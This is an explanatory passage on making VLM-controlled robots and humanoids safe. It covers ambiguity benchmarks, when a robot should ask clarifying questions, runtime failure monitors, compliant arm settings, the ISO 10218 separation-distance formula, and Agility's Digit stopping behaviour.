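With CLUE's yes-or-no version, a robot would rarely ask needless questions, but it would miss more than a third of the ambiguous requests. Using CLUE's attention map instead catches more of them but leads the robot to ask many more needless questions.

### Missing words and extra mugs

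Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, distinguished two reasons a request can be ambiguous. The wording may leave something out, as in "put it on the table", or the scene may contain several matching objects, such as two mugs when someone asks for "the mug". Their benchmark has 480 cases in Japanese, whose speakers often don't mention the object. Each case combines an image from a robot's viewpoint, an instruction and a conversation. Two native speakers checked every case.

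These are the results for Qwen3-VL, the best of five models at recognising ambiguity:

| Kind of request | Recognised as ambiguous | Right object, instruction only | Right object, with the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of the same kind | 32.8% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| Several objects with the same attribute, such as colour | 54.5% | 52.8% | 67.3% |
| An unclear pronoun | 96.7% | 21.3% | 63.9% |
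| An omitted object | 100% | 24.2% | 84.5% |

The model recognised the ambiguity in nearly every request with a missing word, but missed it in more than half of those where the image showed several matching objects. It can detect a missing word from the text alone, but has to search the image to find a second matching object, such as another mug. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. Two of the three Japanese models called nearly everything ambiguous, so their high scores on ambiguous requests are little evidence that they can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones.

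Across all 480 cases, the conversation raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy at finding the object from 63.5% to 79.0%. On ambiguous requests, the gain disappeared when the conversation was irrelevant, so it came from the content. A good answer can help more than the 79.0% suggests, because a quarter of the ambiguous requests came with conversations that deliberately left the ambiguity unresolved. Even when the conversation resolved it, the model chose the right object only about 73% of the time.

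The Qwen3-VL model in this test has eight billion parameters, and larger models may do better. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra usually asked a question when it lacked information, but their test excluded frames in which something hid a key object.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a robot receives 200 requests in a shift and 20 of them are ambiguous. If its rates matched those of CLUE's attention map, it would ask for clarification on 17 of the ambiguous requests and 74 of the 180 clear ones. At ten seconds each, the 91 questions would take only about 15 minutes. The bigger problem is that people who get four needless questions for every useful one may start answering "yes" without listening.

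A robot should ask a question when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would cause, outweighs the inconvenience of asking. If a question takes ten seconds and fetching the wrong box wastes two minutes, the robot should ask when the chance of a mistake is above about 8%. If the mistake would be giving someone cleaning fluid to drink, it should ask at a much lower chance. A robot that uses a single threshold for every task will therefore ask too often when mistakes are minor or too rarely when they are dangerous.

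Training can also make a robot ask too many questions. Abrini and Chetouani point out that every conversation in one large dataset contains at least one question, so a model trained on it always asks, even when the instruction is clear. Good training data would include requests that the robot should carry out without asking.

Asking is less useful when the robot is unsure whether a person is there. It can call out to ask whether anyone is behind the cartons, but someone who is wearing ear protection or has fainted won't answer, so silence isn't good evidence that nobody is there. A remote operator can help, but if he sees only the robot's camera images, the cartons block his view too.

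### Watching the robot while it works

A robot can also start a task correctly and go wrong later. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) added a small monitoring network to π0.5 without retraining the VLA. The monitor receives images from two cameras, the arm's posture and the arm's latest movements. It uses data from eight recent moments to estimate the risk of failure and the task's current stage, such as grasping or placing.

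If the risk stays above a threshold for four checks in a row, the system discards the planned movements and adds a recovery instruction suited to that stage. The VLA then makes the corrective movements and resumes the original task.

The monitor caught 94.9% of the risky moments, but only 61.1% of its alarms were correct. Requiring four checks in a row raised the share of correct interventions to 79.2%. In simulation, with noisy movements and both the object and its destination shifted by ten centimetres, task success rose from 70.9% to 80.2%. Without disturbances, success still rose slightly, from 93.7% to 94.1%, so the false alarms apparently did little harm. A false alarm that sends an arm an unnecessary recovery instruction only adds a few movements, but one that triggers an emergency stop could make a humanoid fall.

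On a real arm, success rose from 82.5% to 88.3% over three tasks with 40 trials each. That is seven more successes in 120 trials, which could be due to chance.

The experiments also give some support to the idea of looking again:

| What the monitor receives | Risky moments caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One moment instead of eight | 75.5% | 48.9% |
| No wrist camera | 80.9% | 52.3% |
| Images only | 82.2% | 58.0% |
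| Posture and movements only | 75.9% | 47.7% |
| Everything | 94.9% | 61.1% |

A second view and a few more moments both helped. The monitor completes each check in under a millisecond, partly because it reduces each camera image to a four-by-four grid of average colours and a few overall colour statistics. That can be enough to detect a failing grasp, but it is far too coarse to show a hand between two cartons. Song and colleagues built the monitor to detect failing tasks, and its 94.9% result does not measure how well it would detect people.

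### Moving more gently near people

*SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025) used a VLM to decide how a Unitree G1 should move its arms. The robot sends one or two images a second to a separate computer, where the VLM fills in a fixed form with entries such as the task, how fragile the object is and whether a person is present. A search program finds the most similar of 16 tested situations and returns a speed and settings for 14 arm joints.

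The most important settings are stiffness, Kp, and damping, Kd. The motor's turning force is

τ = Kp × (target position − actual position) + Kd × (target speed − actual speed) + support against gravity

Near people, the system lowers the arm's stiffness and speed and raises its damping, so that the arm gives way more easily and moves less abruptly. Suppose someone's hand holds a joint still at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its target. With a stiffness of 60, the highest value in the researchers' database, the joint pushes back with 12 newton-metres. With a stiffness of 10, the lowest, it pushes back with 2.

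The robot also sensibly switches to cautious settings if two stored situations match almost equally well, if none matches well enough, or if it loses contact with the other computer. However, the matching check measures only how well the VLM's description fits a stored situation, not whether the description is correct. If the VLM confidently but wrongly records that nobody is present, the robot may find a perfect match for an empty room and not switch to cautious settings.

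Mahmoud and colleagues report that the settings changed as intended in all six tabletop tasks. They don't report contact forces from those tests or how often the VLM overlooked a hand, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

It is also slow. The whole process took up to 1.4 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.24 metres in that time. The joint controller runs on the robot 50 times a second, but it keeps using the old settings until the VLM's answer arrives. Mahmoud and colleagues call the delay unsatisfactory for fast-changing situations.

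### Keeping a safe distance

A robot shouldn't have to wait for a VLM before stopping for a nearby person. Industrial robots often use speed-and-separation monitoring, in which a separate safety system measures the distance to a person and slows or stops the robot before they can touch. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, allows this, and its supplement, ISO/TS 15066, gives the calculation. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the supplement, according to Humanoid Liability's *iso 25785 humanoid safety standards*.

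In slightly simplified notation, the minimum distance is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed. Engineers set v_h at 1.6 metres per second unless the system measures it. T_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

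The next table applies the formula to a walking robot, with 0.3 metres for C and Z together. The stopping times and distances are illustrative:

| Situation | T_r | v_r | T_s | B | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sensor, normal walk | 0.2 s | 1 m/s | 1 s | 0.5 m | 2.9 m |
| Fast sensor, slow walk | 0.2 s | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.1 m | 1.6 m |
| VLM with a delay of 1.4 seconds, normal walk | 1.4 s | 1 m/s | 1 s | 0.5 m | 6.0 m |

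With the VLM's delay, the robot would have to stop for anyone within six metres, which would make it useless in most stockrooms. Slowing down with a fast sensor nearly halves that distance.

The formula works only if the robot can see the person at that distance. A man behind cartons may become visible only when he stands up a metre away, too close for the robot to stop even from the slow walk. The robot can therefore treat the edge of every blind spot as a place where a person might appear, and slow down until it could stop in time. To do this, it needs to recognise that it can't see behind the stack, but it doesn't need to know whether the brown shape is a man. If even its slowest walk is too fast, it has to take another route or get a better view first.

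BSI notes that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The formula also doesn't account for falls, although a humanoid as tall as a person can stop two steps away from someone and still hit them if it topples.

### Why a legged robot can't just switch off

An industrial arm can usually stop safely by cutting its power, because brakes then lock its joints, but a standing humanoid collapses without power. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Agility uses a category 1 stop for its humanoid, Digit. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop gently without falling over.

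Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, that had its safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can step in if the main software makes a bad decision, and gave staff at the site a control pendant. It still kept the robots behind barriers because these measures couldn't guarantee people's safety.

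On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. The company plans to ship it in 2027. Its software continuously looks for people, and when it detects someone, the robot avoids them, stops or sits down. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*). Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*).

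Kneeling lowers a robot's centre of mass, and halving the height of that centre halves the energy released if the robot falls. A robot resting on the floor also needs less active balancing and may be able to switch off its motors without falling. But getting down takes time, and a robot that kneels in a narrow aisle could block someone's way out.

The launch reports give no figures for how often Digit 5 misses people or kneels for no reason. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). But earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people beside it. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels.

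### What a protective layer can't prevent

A separate safety layer helps most if it fails in different situations from the main policy. If each misses 4% of people and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person 0.16% of the time. If both rely on the same camera and the same glare blinds them, the combined rate could be as high as 4%. Running the safety layer on a separate computer doesn't fix this if it receives the same poor image.

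The layer can also face the same ambiguity as the policy. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that a robot approaching her in an aisle must first recognise that she is a human, "not a stone pillar". A simpler system that stops for any unexpected object doesn't need to make this distinction, but it will also stop for every carton left in the aisle.

Even a layer that detects everyone would prevent only some of the harm:

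| What goes wrong | Would a distance monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The robot walks towards a worker its policy has mistaken for cartons | Yes, if the monitor detects him in time |
| A hidden worker stands up right beside the robot | Only if the robot has already slowed down enough |
| The robot hands someone cleaning fluid instead of water | Not if it allows handovers |
| The robot slowly pours hot water where a cup used to be | Only if it keeps the robot away from everyone |
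| The robot mistakes a collapsed person for someone exercising | No, and it may keep the robot from helping |

Limiting speed and force doesn't stop a robot from handing over the wrong item either. The robot would need to check the item before letting go, such as by reading the label and asking the recipient to confirm it. This still relies on the robot's perception, but it gives the recipient a chance to catch a mistake.

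Handovers also conflict with distance monitoring. A robot that always stops two metres away can't give anyone a mug, so the layer has to let it come closer for some tasks and limit its force instead. If the VLM decides when a task counts as a handover, it could mistake a passer-by for someone reaching for the mug and switch off the distance rule. A button press from the person receiving the mug would be slower, but the robot couldn't misread it in the same way.
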